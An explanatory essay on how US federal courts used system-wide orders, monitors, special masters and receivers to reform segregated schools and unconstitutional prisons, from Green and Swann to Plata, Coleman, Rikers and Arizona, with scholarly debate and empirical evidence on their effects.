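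Three judges in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama heard *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham Board of Education* (1958). They agreed that the families had waited long enough, and wrote that no intellectually honest person would deny that the states had passed these laws in response to *Brown*, but they upheld the law. The board might have had a proper reason to refuse, such as full classrooms, and the families had offered no evidence about classrooms or buses, though they could hardly disprove a reason the board had never given. The judges presumed that the board would apply the law fairly, and left room for a later challenge if it did not. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in one sentence, on the same limited grounds, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham Board of Education of Jefferson County, Alabama* (1958).

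### How an individual procedure preserved segregation

Default school assignments did the most to preserve segregation. Virginia's placement law sent every child back each year to the school they had attended before, unless the family applied for another and a state board agreed. Since Virginia had assigned those schools by race, no official had to make a new racist decision to keep them segregated. Black families who wanted a transfer had to apply, sit through tests and interviews, and risk losing a job or worse. A lawyer in *Shuttlesworth* told the judges that one Black child had entered a white school in Alabama and left after three weeks because of pressure from the community.

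Suppose a district has 10,000 Black pupils, and 60 of them apply to white schools. The board refuses all 60, citing poor preparation for some, crowding for others and the risk of friction for the rest. Each refusal looks like a judgment about one child. To see the pattern, a judge would have to compare the applicants with white pupils who had the same marks, but nobody assessed those pupils because the board had assigned them to white schools by default. If the judge finds that half the refusals were wrong and reverses them, only 30 of the 10,000 Black pupils change schools.

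Courts also required Black parents who objected to the whole school system to complain first about their own child's placement. In May 1963, nine years after *Brown*, a federal judge refused to order Birmingham to desegregate its schools because the plaintiffs had not first used the remedies in the placement law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### *Green* puts the duty on the school board

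New Kent County in rural Virginia had two schools, one for each race. Black and white families lived throughout the county, and 21 buses drove overlapping routes to keep their children apart. By September 1964 no Black pupil had applied to the white school under the placement law, and when Black families sued in 1965, the board asked the court to dismiss the case on that ground.

Five months later, the board sought to keep its federal funding by adopting a "freedom-of-choice" plan, which let each family pick either school. After three years, 115 Black children attended the formerly white school, but 85% of Black pupils were still at the all-Black school, which no white child had chosen. The US Commission on Civil Rights had found that poverty, harassment by classmates and fear of retaliation kept many Black families across the South from using such plans.

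In *Green v. County School Board of New Kent County* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the county's "freedom-of-choice" desegregation plan because it left parents and children to do the board's job. The board had to eliminate discrimination "root and branch" and produce a plan that "promises realistically to work now". Judges had to assess such plans by their results and keep control of the case until segregation was gone. The Court suggested that the board could easily desegregate by drawing a line down the middle of the county or by sending the younger children to one school and the older ones to the other.

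Under the placement laws, a family had to show that race explained one refusal. After *Green*, the number of Black and white pupils in each school was evidence against the board, which had to explain it. Other districts still used the old timetable of "all deliberate speed" to delay. In September 1969 Justice Hugo Black, ruling alone at an early stage of *Alexander v. Holmes County Board of Education* (1969), blamed the continued segregation in Mississippi largely on that phrase. The next month, the full Court told districts to desegregate at once.

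### *Swann* and the tools of a system-level order

Charlotte, North Carolina, had 107 schools and more than 84,000 pupils, too many to desegregate by dividing the district in two. In 1965 a judge approved a plan that assigned pupils to schools by neighbourhood and let them transfer freely. By 1969 about 14,000 of the 24,000 Black pupils attended schools that were at least 99% Black. The rules no longer mentioned race, but earlier officials had built schools in Black neighbourhoods and sized them for the number of Black pupils living nearby, so sending children to the nearest school kept them segregated.

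The district judge asked the school board for a better plan at least three times. When the board failed to produce an acceptable one, he appointed John Finger, an expert in school administration, to write one. The two plans differed most for the 76 elementary schools. The board's version redrew zones but left more than half of the Black pupils in nine schools that were 86% to 100% Black. Finger also grouped inner-city schools with suburban ones and bused children between them, so that every school would be 9% to 38% Black.

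In *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Board of Education* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order and approved three tools. Judges could use the district's racial makeup, here 71% white and 29% Black, as a starting point, though not as a fixed quota for each school. They could also redraw attendance zones, even joining areas on opposite sides of a city, and require busing. Under the order, elementary pupils would ride about seven miles, for at most 35 minutes, while the district's existing bus trips averaged 15 miles and took over an hour. The order therefore does not seem to have placed an unusual burden on children.

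The Court also set limits. A judge could step in only after finding a constitutional violation that local authorities had failed to fix, and the violation determined how far the remedy could go. Once a district had ended official discrimination, it did not have to rebalance its schools every time families moved.

### From one whipping to the whole prison

Federal judges had long refused to hear most complaints about life in prison because they thought prison officials should run prisons. Lawyers call this the *hands-off doctrine*. In *Cooper v. Pate* (1964) the Supreme Court let Thomas Cooper, a Muslim prisoner in Illinois, sue officials who he said had denied him religious publications because of his faith. Prisoners could now get a hearing on how officials treated them, but reviewing one practice did not give a judge control of the prison.

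Arkansas held most of its prisoners on two large farms, Cummins and Tucker, where they worked the fields without pay. The state saved money on staff by arming some prisoners, called *trusties*, to guard the others. Wardens whipped men with a leather strap for poor work or disobedience. In *Talley v. Stephens* (1965), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas heard complaints from three prisoners about the whippings, among other things. The morning after Winston Talley testified, a warden called him out of the cotton field, hit him nine times and remarked that it might teach him not to lie in court.

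Judge J. Smith Henley barred the prison from whipping the three men until it had proper safeguards, which he left the prison board to write. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Talley v. Stephens*, he also permanently barred officials from interfering with prisoners' access to the courts. He wrote that courts could not take over the management of prisons or review every convict's complaint.

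The board issued rules in January 1966 that limited a whipping to ten lashes and required approval from a panel of at least two officials. Six months later, prison staff gave a prisoner, Lyle Ernst, ten lashes twice within 45 minutes. In *Jackson v. Bishop* (1967), two other judges of the same court banned whipping on bare skin and two instruments of torture, one of which gave electric shocks. They again left the prison free to use the strap once it had better safeguards. They also said that they could not review each decision to punish a prisoner, though such safeguards would need someone to review each one.

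On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit banned the strap altogether in *Jackson v. Bishop* (1968), regardless of safeguards. Judge Harry Blackmun doubted that any rules would prevent abuse. A complete ban was also far easier to enforce, because any whipping would violate it and nobody had to find out how many lashes a warden had given or who had approved them.

But the prison still needed a way to punish people, and it turned to isolation. By the time of *Holt v. Sarver* (1969), Cummins had 11 isolation cells, each about eight feet by ten, which held four men on average and sometimes ten or eleven. Prisoners in the open barracks were in danger too, with 17 stabbings in 18 months, four of them fatal. Henley found both conditions unconstitutional. He ordered the state's commissioner of corrections to report his plans within 30 days, and suggested adding paid guards and putting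 fewer men in each cell. The prisoners had not challenged the trusty system, so Henley did not rule on it, though he said he doubted it was constitutional.

The worst overcrowding in the cells ended, but the barracks remained dangerous. Prisoners then brought eight class actions challenging the prison system itself, which, as far as Henley knew, no prisoners had done before. In *Holt v. Sarver* (1970), he described a prison in which trusties did more than 90% of the work relating to inmates. Cummins had 35 paid employees for nearly 1,000 men, and only two of those employees were on guard at night. Trusties sold food from the kitchen, handled prison records and decided who could see the doctor.

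Henley wrote that nobody could judge the trusties, the barracks, the isolation cells and the lack of rehabilitation separately, because "each affects the other". The trusties, for example, affected medical care. In 1969 Henley had rejected the prisoners' complaint about medical facilities, which were poor but not unconstitutional. In 1970 he saw that access was the larger problem, which he could not have found by looking only at the infirmary. A prisoner who could not pay the trusties might never get there or receive his medicine.

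He declared the whole system unconstitutional and gave the state until April 1, about six weeks, to submit a plan. At a minimum, the state had to take away the trusties' power over other prisoners, put paid staff in charge of the field squads, divide the barracks into smaller units and protect men from assault. He refused to accept lack of money as an excuse, because any prison system Arkansas ran had to be constitutional.

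Even that order did not fix the prisons. Henley ended his supervision in 1973 because conditions had improved, but the appeals court reversed him and made him examine the prisons again. In *Finney v. Hutto* (1976), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, he limited the number of men in each isolation cell, required a bunk for each of them, banned a baked food paste that he had accepted in 1969, and capped punitive isolation at 30 days. The state appealed the cap, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Hutto v. Finney* (1978), partly because the state had not fully complied with earlier orders and partly because crowding, violence and long stays in the cells made one another worse.

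### Fuller's objection

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, argued that courts are the wrong bodies for problems of this kind. His essay *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* circulated from 1957 and appeared in print in 1978, after his death. It can be set out in four steps:

1. What distinguishes a court from other decision-makers is that the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments.
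2. They can do this only if they know which question the judge will decide.
3. In some problems, which Fuller called *polycentric*, every choice changes all the others, so each possible answer raises new questions and affects new people.
4. Nobody can present evidence and arguments on all those possibilities, so a court cannot decide such a problem properly.

One of Fuller's examples was a collector who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". A museum may want a particular Renoir more or less depending on which other paintings it will get, so a judge cannot award the paintings one at a time. Similarly, if a judge moves 300 pupils to one high school, another school has 300 empty desks, the bus routes change and some teachers are in the wrong building. Fuller predicted that a judge who tried to resolve such a problem would produce an unworkable answer, abandon proper procedure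 by consulting people outside the hearing, or simplify the problem until a court could decide it. He thought such problems should be left to managers or negotiation.

Fuller accepted that almost every case has some polycentric elements, and his critics built on that concession. Jeff King, in *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* (2008), pointed out that judges routinely decide tax cases whose effects spread through the economy. Theodore Eisenberg and Stephen Yeazell argued in 1980 that judges had long managed bankrupt companies, trusts and estates. By a count published in 1934, American courts had put more than a thousand railroads into receivership since 1870. Running a railroad involves at least as many connected choices as running a prison. These precedents show that courts can supervise a complicated organisation, but they are less helpful in deciding whether judges should do so when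 the organisation belongs to a state whose voters disagree about what it should spend.

The Arkansas cases suggest another reply, which is that narrow orders have side effects too. After the appeals court considered whipping separately and banned the strap, isolation was the only severe punishment left, and that probably helped fill the cells that Henley found unconstitutional six months later. A judge reviewing the whole prison could at least ask what would replace the strap.

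Judges also avoided solving the whole problem themselves. Henley and the judge in Charlotte told officials to propose a plan, which left the officials to balance staff, buildings and money. The judges kept their cases open, so they could correct an order that went wrong. Fuller's argument is much weaker against judges who work this way than against a judge who has to give one final answer.

His first premise, about taking part, is harder to dismiss. Thousands of parents cannot all testify about a busing plan. Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, replied that people have a right to have their interests represented, not a right to appear in person. But people with the same legal claim may want different things. Derrick Bell, a former civil rights lawyer, argued in *Serving Two Masters* (1976) that some lawyers pressed for racial balance when the Black parents they represented cared more about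 the quality of their children's schools. So a judge who makes an order for a whole class of plaintiffs needs some way to hear from members who disagree with their lawyers.

### Chayes and Fiss on the new kind of lawsuit

In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), Abram Chayes, another Harvard law professor, described what judges were already doing and compared it with the kind of lawsuit most lawyers had learned about as students.

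| | Traditional lawsuit | Public law litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two opposed sides | Many people and groups, who may join or leave |
| Facts | What happened between the two sides | How an institution works, and what different orders would do |
| Remedy | Usually money for a past wrong | A plan for the future, often negotiated |
| Judge | An umpire | An active organiser who uses experts and special masters |
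| Ending | The judgment closes the case | The court stays involved |

Chayes thought judges had advantages in this role because they did not have to win elections, could tailor an order to one institution, and got information from opposing lawyers that an agency's staff might filter out. But his description does not show that the orders worked, and an active judge can order the wrong thing.

In *The Forms of Justice* (1979), Fiss argued that judges should take on this role because large organisations shape much of people's lives, and the way an organisation works can violate people's rights even if no single official is to blame. He reasoned that punishing one wrong leaves the organisation working the same way, so the violations will continue. He concluded that judges should target the organisation and treat individual incidents mainly as evidence about it.

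Arkansas supports the third premise well. Punishing one corrupt trusty would have achieved little, because the state would have given his gun and his keys to another prisoner. The second premise needs proof in each case, since an organisation with thousands of employees will have some bad incidents even if it is well run.

### What made the wider orders possible

First, the plaintiffs sued as a *class*, a group whose members share a legal claim. *Talley* protected three men, and the prison went on whipping others. A class also makes it harder for an institution to end a case by giving one person what they want, as the Australian government did when it recalculated Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt bill to zero. A rule the federal courts adopted in 1966 allows a class to seek an order when the defendant has treated the whole group in the same way.

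The judge also had to make a finding about the institution. In *Green* this was simple, because Virginia had openly created separate schools and the enrolment figures showed that they still existed. In *Rizzo v. Goode* (1976), the Supreme Court threw out an order that required Philadelphia's police to handle complaints differently. The plaintiffs had proved about 20 violations in a force of 7,500 officers, but had not linked them to any policy of the officials they sued. Twenty violations could result from a badly run department or from a few violent officers, and a judge needs evidence about training, supervision and discipline to tell which.

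Finally, the order had to govern the institution's future conduct. Awarding Talley damages would have left the prison free to whip other men and pay them too. In *Holt v. Sarver* (1970), Henley found that none of the prisoners had made a case for individual relief. They instead won changes to the prison that also covered everyone Arkansas would send there later.

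## How courts monitored schools and prisons under an order

Judge Henley could order Arkansas to take power away from its armed prisoners, but he could not check for himself who was guarding the barracks at Cummins at night. He depended on prison officials for that information because they kept the staff rosters and infirmary records. Hiring guards and rebuilding barracks also took years, during which wardens and governors changed. Unless someone monitors a structural injunction, the judge may not learn that officials have disobeyed it until another prisoner manages to bring a case.

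### The steps of a monitoring regime

Judges in school and prison cases came to use a similar sequence of steps, though few cases went through all of them. For example, a judge might find that sick prisoners wait too long to see a doctor.

1. An expert measures the *baseline* by checking a sample of past requests, and finds that the prison met 60% of them within 14 days. Without this figure, nobody can tell later whether the order improved anything.
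2. The judge sets a *compliance metric*, a measured quantity with a threshold. Here the prison must meet 90% of requests within 14 days. The order also has to define which requests count.
3. The judge gives a monitor *access*, which means the right to enter the prison, copy files and talk to staff and prisoners in private.
4. The monitor sends *periodic reports* to the judge and to both sides, who can dispute the findings.
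5. If the prison reaches only 70%, it gets *a chance to cure* the failure by a deadline, usually under a plan that it writes itself.
6. If it misses the deadline, the judge can hold officials in *contempt*, a formal finding that they disobeyed the court, and fine them until they comply.
7. If fines fail, the judge can order a *takeover* and appoint a receiver to run the medical service.
8. Once the prison has stayed above 90% for long enough that the improvement seems likely to last, the judge grants *release* from supervision, often one part at a time.

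### A special master in the Texas prisons

In 1972 a Texas prisoner named David Ruíz sent a federal court a handwritten complaint. Judge William Wayne Justice combined it with others into a class action, *Ruiz v. Estelle*, and heard 349 witnesses over 159 days of trial. In December 1980 he found that crowding, violence, poor medical care and unfair discipline made conditions across the state's prisons unconstitutional. The next year he appointed a special master, Vincent Nathan, a lawyer who had done similar work in an Ohio prison case.

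Nathan hired monitors, who could enter any prison, read its records and interview staff and prisoners confidentially. He could also hold hearings and report his findings to the judge. In 1982 a federal appeals court left most of these powers in place but told him to stay out of the daily management of the prisons. It also held that the judge should presume Nathan's findings correct only when they came from a formal hearing. This requirement gave Texas a fair chance to contest the evidence, but it also delayed findings based on what monitors saw during their visits.

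The monitors' access to the prisons mattered most in the dispute over *building tenders*, prisoners whom Texas used to control other prisoners, much as Arkansas used its trusties. State law had banned the practice in 1973, and officials insisted they had given it up. The judge didn't believe them and ordered them to end the practice, but they kept denying it existed. Nathan's monitors then went into the prisons and documented it in a 1981 report. In 1982 the state agreed to dismantle the system and hire more guards.

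Texas also resisted by appealing, accusing Nathan's staff of stirring up the prisoners, and missing deadlines for years. On the last day of 1986, Judge Justice held the state in contempt and threatened fines of about $800,000 a day. Texas then committed money to compliance and never paid the fines. Nathan's office closed in 1990, but the court supervised the prisons until 2002, thirty years after Ruíz wrote his complaint.

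### Boston and the *Green* checklist

In school cases, judges used a checklist drawn from *Green*, where the Supreme Court had named the parts of New Kent County's school system that segregation affected: pupils, teachers, other staff, transport, extracurricular activities and buildings. These became known as the *Green factors*. A monitor could count the pupils and teachers of each race in every school, compare bus journeys and inspect the buildings. In *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992), the Supreme Court let judges release a district from supervision one factor at a time, so a district that had desegregated its buses but not its teaching staff could regain control of the buses.

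The checklist is less useful inside the classroom. A school can have the right proportion of Black and white pupils and still put most of the Black pupils in its lowest classes, and a count of enrolment would not show this.

In Boston, Judge W. Arthur Garrity found in June 1974 that the elected School Committee had deliberately segregated the city's schools. The committee openly opposed his orders, so he could hardly rely on its reports. In 1975 he set up a Citywide Coordinating Council of about 40 residents to monitor desegregation, along with councils of parents at individual schools. These volunteers knew the schools well and could see what was happening every day, but they could not force anyone to fix problems.

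When trouble continued at South Boston High School, Garrity heard evidence, visited the school and, in December 1975, took it out of the school committee's control and put it into receivership. The committee kept control of the rest of the system, so a takeover can be much narrower than the order it enforces. In 1982 Garrity gave the monitoring to the state board of education, whose professional staff inspected the schools and reported twice a year. This let him withdraw gradually while monitoring continued. He closed the case in 1990.

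### California's failed settlement on medical care

Court intervention escalated further in California than in Boston or Texas. The case now called *Plata v. Newsom* began in 2001 as a prisoners' class action over medical care. The state settled in 2002 and promised to hire medical staff, audit medical records and keep emergency clinics open around the clock. California added about $194 million to its budget over five years to fix the problems, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), which advises the state legislature on the budget.

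Judge Thelton Henderson reviewed the results in 2005. The prisons still lacked qualified doctors and nurses, medical records were in disarray, and on average one prisoner died needlessly every six or seven days. In some prisons, 80% of nursing posts were empty. Fining the state would not have filled those posts quickly, since the department had shown it could not manage the service even with extra money. Henderson decided to appoint a receiver, who took over in 2006.

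The order suspended the prison chief's authority over medical care and gave it to the receiver, who could hire and fire staff, sign contracts, set budgets and ask the court to waive state laws. He used a waiver to raise doctors' base pay from $150,000 to as much as $300,000 without the usual union bargaining. The legislature still votes on the money, but the receiver can ask the judge to order the state to pay. J. Clark Kelso replaced the first receiver, Robert Sillen, in January 2008, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Plata v. Newsom*, and still held the post in June 2026.

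The LAO found that yearly health care spending, adjusted for inflation, rose from $7,400 per prisoner in 2005–06 to $32,700 in 2021–22, while the number of health care posts rose from about 3 to 15 for every 100 prisoners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that preventable deaths had fallen dramatically and no longer occurred at the old rate of one a week.

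A receiver's wide powers did not prevent long delays. The programme to build and renovate prison clinics had 31 projects, all due by 2017, but design errors and safety requirements delayed them. *Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report* (Kelso, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected finish.

### The limit of 137.5%

An older case, *Coleman*, filed in 1990, concerned mental health care in the same prisons. A judge found the care unconstitutional and in 1995 appointed a special master to monitor improvements. By 2006, overcrowding was hindering both the *Plata* receiver and the *Coleman* special master. The prisons held nearly twice as many people as they were designed for, so new doctors had nowhere to treat patients and the number of patients kept growing faster than the staff.

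Lawyers in both cases asked for a limit on the prison population, which only a three-judge panel can order under federal law. In August 2009 the panel told California to reduce the population to 137.5% of design capacity within two years. *Design capacity* roughly means one person per cell and no bunk beds in dormitories, so prisons designed for 1,000 people could hold 1,375. The limit applied to the whole system, so the state could keep some prisons fuller than others. At the time, the system was at about 188% of design capacity and held about 39,000 more people than the limit allowed.

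The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four in *Brown v. Plata* (2011). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that narrower remedies had failed over many years, despite more than 70 orders in *Coleman*. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that only prisoners who had been refused necessary care had a valid claim, yet the order would free healthy ones. Kennedy answered that healthy prisoners fall ill and are therefore the system's "next potential victims". On Scalia's view, a court could not help these prisoners until each had been harmed. Kennedy's view fits the evidence better, since crowding affected whoever needed a doctor next, but Scalia had a point that the judges were making broad predictions about what would improve care.

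A head count is a good measure of compliance because anyone can check it. But California could also meet the court's limit on its prison population by moving people. It sent more than 10,000 prisoners to other states, and a 2011 law shifted responsibility for many offenders to the counties. The state's prisons have been under the limit since February 2015, but the limit did not cover county jails, so meeting it does not show what medical care people received there.

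### How inspectors scored care and prisons went back to the state

The receiver also needed an outside measure of his own work. Since 2008, California's Office of the Inspector General has sent doctors, nurses and other inspectors to each prison. In the *compliance review*, inspectors sample records and ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a nurse saw a patient on time. The usual scale rates 85% or more as proficient, 75% to just under 85% as adequate, and anything lower as inadequate. In the *case review*, clinicians read selected patients' full records and judge the quality of their care. If a nurse sees a man with chest pain within an hour but sends him away with antacids during a heart attack, the prison passes the timing question but fails the review of his case.

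Fifteen years into these inspections, in October 2023, the LAO counted 23 adequate prisons, 11 inadequate ones and none that was proficient.

The receiver, Kelso, returns prisons to California one at a time. He reviews about 25 indicators, including inspection results, and consults lawyers for the prisoners and the department. If he thinks a prison can keep providing adequate care without him, he returns it to the state, but he can take it back. Poor care at one prison therefore doesn't delay the return of others. Correctional News' *California Regains Oversight of Folsom State Prison* describes an early return. Inspectors had rated Folsom adequate, and Kelso called the return a "revocable delegation." By June 2026 he had returned 31 prisons, three of which have since closed, and had three left.

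An inspection score does not decide whether a prison is returned, however. *Plata et al v. Brown et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018) describes the return of the California Correctional Center in March 2018. A month earlier, court experts had reviewed 55 patients there with serious conditions and found adequate care in only 30 cases. The experts deliberately chose higher-risk patients, so the figure does not apply to everyone in the prison, but those patients were the most likely to die from poor care. Anyone who disagreed with a return could ask the judge to reverse it, but had to prove that the receiver was wrong.

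A more recent example is the California Health Care Facility, a $900 million prison for the sickest patients, which Kelso returned on March 3, 2026. Inspectors rated it inadequate on both reviews during the same four-month reporting period. Kelso may have had good reasons to think its managers could fix the problems, and he can still revoke the decision. But prisoners' lawyers can't easily challenge a return if no particular score would have prevented it.

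### Fines and a second receiver in California

The *Coleman* special master monitored mental health care in California's prisons for three decades, and the court issued dozens of further orders, according to the Prison Law Office's *Coleman v. Newsom*. Understaffing persisted. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Coleman, et al v. Schwarzenegger, et al*, Judge Kimberly Mueller eventually held three defendants in contempt and imposed fines of $112 million.

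San Quentin News reported that in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding but threw out the part of the fines that exceeded what the state had saved on salaries. The court sent the calculation back to Mueller. Suppose California saves $25,000 a month by leaving a psychiatrist's post empty and pays the same amount in fines. The state breaks even, so the fines give officials little reason to go through the trouble of hiring someone.

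With suicide rates at a record high, Mueller looked for a receiver. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that three candidates had passed up the job before she nominated Colette Peters, a former head of the federal prison system. Peters became California's second receiver on August 27, 2025, as the first, the *Plata* receiver, was handing back his last prisons. She can manage mental health care as if she were the head of the state's prison department. *Receiver's First Quarterly Report* (2026) describes visits to prisons and regular meetings with both sides' lawyers, the governor's office and the *Plata* receiver.

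### Rikers Island and Arizona

A monitor oversaw Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex, for a decade. In a case called *Nunez*, prisoners sued over violence by guards, and a 2015 consent decree made Steve Martin the monitor. Martin had been the Texas prison system's general counsel during *Ruiz*. In November 2024 Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt, and in January 2026 she appointed a *remediation manager*, effectively a receiver, with broad authority to carry out the reforms.

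Martin stayed on as monitor, so the person who measures progress is not the person responsible for achieving it. Kost (2026) reported in *NYC jail reform seemed on track* that in September 2026 Martin accused the city's correction department of "actively engaging in efforts to evade transparency". Later that month, the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026) concluded that the constitutional violations persisted and in some cases may have worsened. Martin's team called the jails' problems "polycentric", Fuller's word for disputes he thought courts could not resolve.

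In early December the federal monitor still warned of a continuing risk of harm at Rikers Island (Lau, 2026, *An ‘ongoing risk of harm’ on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor*). Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to close Rikers by 2032 (Associated Press, 2026, *Mamdani sets plan to close NYC's notorious Rikers Island jail*). New buildings might make supervision easier, but guards who abandon their posts at Rikers could do the same elsewhere.

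Arizona prisoners sued over health care in 2012, and a 2014 settlement set precise targets through more than 100 performance measures. In 2018 a judge fined the state about $1.4 million, or $1,000 for each of 1,445 failures to meet them. The failures continued, and Judge Roslyn Silver scrapped the settlement in 2021, held a trial and issued a detailed injunction in 2023. In February 2026 she ordered a receivership, and in July she chose a receiver with almost unlimited control over staffing and spending, according to *Judge seizes control of Arizona's prisons healthcare system* (Fischer, 2026).

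The receiver was due to take charge of health care for 25,000 prisoners on October 19. Justice Elena Kagan refused to delay the takeover, as Associated Press' *Supreme Court denies Arizona’s bid to delay start of takeover of healthcare* (2026) reported, but a federal appeals court blocked it three days before the start date. ABC News' *Appeals court blocks start of takeover of healthcare operations in Arizona prisons* (2026) explains that the appeals court saw a risk of irreparable harm to Arizona if the state later won its appeal. The receiver may keep planning in the meantime. Arizona's lawyers argue that Silver should have tried intermediate measures first, but after a settlement, fines, a trial and an injunction, it is hard to see what measure short of a takeover would have worked. While the takeover is on hold, the prisoners continue to receive the care that Silver found dangerous.

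### Comparing monitors, special masters and receivers

Judges adapt these jobs to each case, and the titles can mislead, as New York's "remediation manager" does. The usual differences are these:

| | Monitor | Special master | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Inspects, reports and recommends | May also hold hearings and propose findings of fact | Runs all or part of the institution |
| Information | Visits, interviews and the institution's records | The same, plus testimony at hearings | Direct control of the staff who produce the records |
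| Cost | Fees for a team of experts | Fees for a team and for hearings | Often a small office, but the changes it makes can cost billions |
| Appointment | Often chosen by both sides and approved by the judge | By the judge | By the judge |
| Threat to independence | Needs the cooperation of the institution it criticises | May become attached to a plan it helped to design | May judge its own success |

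The institution under the order usually pays for the oversight. In California, the office of the receiver, Kelso, itself spent $827,592 from January to April 2026, about $2.5 million a year at that rate. The state spent $3.3 billion on prison medical care in 2021–22, more than a thousand times as much, although that budget also pays for many of the managers who work under him. Because the remedy costs far more than the oversight, a state that complains about a receiver's fees is usually worried about the cost of doctors and buildings.

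A monitor who bills by the hour earns more if the violations continue, while an institution that pays the bills has a reason to question every visit. A judge can limit both problems by approving the budget in advance. Letting both sides choose the monitor makes it harder for either to call the monitor biased, but it may exclude candidates who have criticised similar institutions. If the judge alone chooses, neither side can veto a candidate, but there may still be few strong candidates, as Mueller found when three people passed up the *Coleman* job.

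A receiver gets better information than a monitor because staff must answer to the receiver. But someone else should check the receiver's results, as California's inspector general does for prison medical care and Steve Martin, the court-appointed monitor, does at Rikers.

### How officials can meet a target without improving care

In 2018 Michael Golding, the chief psychiatrist of California's prison system, reported that his own department was giving the *Coleman* court misleading figures. One compliance metric was the share of patients who saw a psychiatrist on time. Golding said officials had loosened the definition of a "monthly" appointment and restarted the clock when a patient moved to another prison. In December 2019 Judge Mueller found that officials had knowingly presented misleading information to the court and its special master.

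Suppose a patient should see a psychiatrist every 30 days. He moves to another prison on day 25, the department restarts its count, and he sees a psychiatrist 29 days after the move. He has waited 54 days, but the department records 29 and counts the appointment as on time. If it moves enough patients, its compliance rate can rise while patients wait longer. An auditor who only checks that the dates are correct will miss the problem, because no one has to falsify them.

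By then the special master had monitored the department for more than 20 years, but it took an insider who knew how staff calculated the figures to expose the change. Monitors can reduce this risk by writing the definitions into the order, requiring notice of any change and recalculating the results from the raw appointment dates. They can also publish a list of the indicators they exclude. The Receiver's Compliance Team's *SCC CQI Report* (2026), an audit of mental health care at one California prison, does this in an appendix, so lawyers can ask whether the omissions make the prison look better.

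### Individual complaints as evidence for monitors

Individual complaints still mattered after judges issued system-wide orders. Prisoners could tell a monitor which clinic to visit, which guard to ask about and which records to request. Private interviews were especially important because prisoners had good reason to fear retaliation like that against Winston Talley in the Arkansas cotton field. At Rikers, the monitoring team's September 2026 report used three recent deaths to illustrate basic failures of supervision, including officers leaving their posts.

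A single complaint can also expose a problem that the compliance metrics do not cover. In *Armstrong*, a California case about prisoners with disabilities, the prisoners' lawyers regularly visit prisons to interview people and check whether the state is following the court's orders. They scheduled six tours during the four months covered by Kelso's June 2026 report, then cancelled one and added two. At the Richard J. Donovan prison near San Diego, prisoners had told the lawyers that guards were beating people with disabilities and punishing those who asked for help. If a prisoner is too frightened to ask for a wheelchair, the prison has no refusal to record, so the abuse could make its compliance figures look better.

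Lawyers for prisoners gave a judge dozens of sworn statements describing abuse by guards. In September 2020 she ordered the prison to put body cameras on its guards, and in 2021 she extended the requirement to five more prisons. One prisoner's account of a beating might have led to discipline for one guard, but dozens of similar accounts gave the judge grounds to change how the whole prison supervised its staff. The cameras also gave later complainants evidence that did not depend on a guard's word.

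## What the institution-wide orders achieved and why they were restricted

Monitors could tell a judge whether a school board or prison was obeying an order, but it was harder to tell whether pupils and prisoners were better off than they would have been without one. Economists have tried to measure this by comparing districts and states that came under orders in different years. Most of their results appeared after Congress and the Supreme Court had made such orders harder to win and easier to end.

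### Judges, Congress and the integration of Southern schools

For a decade after *Brown*, almost no Black children in the South attended school with white children. The share then rose very fast. Kent Roach (2021), in *Remedies for Human Rights Violations*, takes these figures from the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg:

| School year | Black children in the South at school with whites | What had happened by then |
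|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | 1.2% | A decade of lawsuits under *Brown* |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% | The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and large federal grants to schools from 1965 |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% | *Green* (1968), *Alexander* (1969) and *Swann* (1971) |

In *The Hollow Hope*, Rosenberg argued that the courts achieved very little until Congress acted and federal money was at stake. The 1964 Act let federal agencies withhold money from segregated schools. That threat meant little until the next year, when Congress raised federal aid to education from a few million dollars to more than a billion a year. A school board that could drag out a lawsuit for ten years would feel the loss of a federal grant immediately. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights similarly wrote in the 1960s that a decade of litigation had produced "only token compliance".

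Rosenberg's argument explains the first two rows of the table better than the third. *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2010) found that districts with more federal money at risk in 1966 were more likely to desegregate just enough to keep it. The later court orders did more to put Black and white pupils in the same schools. The table doesn't show this difference, because it counts a Black child with one white schoolmate the same as a child in a fully mixed school.

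*Enforcing Desegregation* (2024), a case study of Macon County, Alabama, describes how a federal court made the Justice Department a party to the case and brought about major changes before Congress legislated against school segregation.

The timing suggests that judges and Congress needed each other's help to desegregate schools. Rucker Johnson's *Long-run Impacts of School Desegregation & School Quality on Adult Attainments* (2011) reports that districts that received their first court order before 1965 took more than ten years on average to carry out a major plan, while those that received one later took a year or two.

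### What the orders did for Black pupils

Johnson used a survey that has followed American families since 1968. He compared children born between 1945 and 1970 in districts that eventually came under a court order, looking at those who finished school just before the order and those who were still at school when it came. A Black pupil who had turned 18 before the order got nothing from it, while his younger brother might get five years of schooling under it. The date of the first order depended a good deal on where civil rights lawyers sued and how fast the local court worked, so Johnson treated it as close to random.

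He estimated that five years under an order raised a Black child's chance of finishing high school by about 14 percentage points, raised later wages by about 15%, and cut the yearly risk of poverty in adulthood by 11 points. White pupils' outcomes did not change. Comparisons between siblings gave similar results.

He estimates that desegregation from elementary school onwards cut the chance of ever going to jail or prison by 22 percentage points. This figure is hard to believe, because only 8% of the Black people in his sample had ever been to either. The sample included fewer than 4,500 Black people spread over more than 600 districts, which makes odd results likely.

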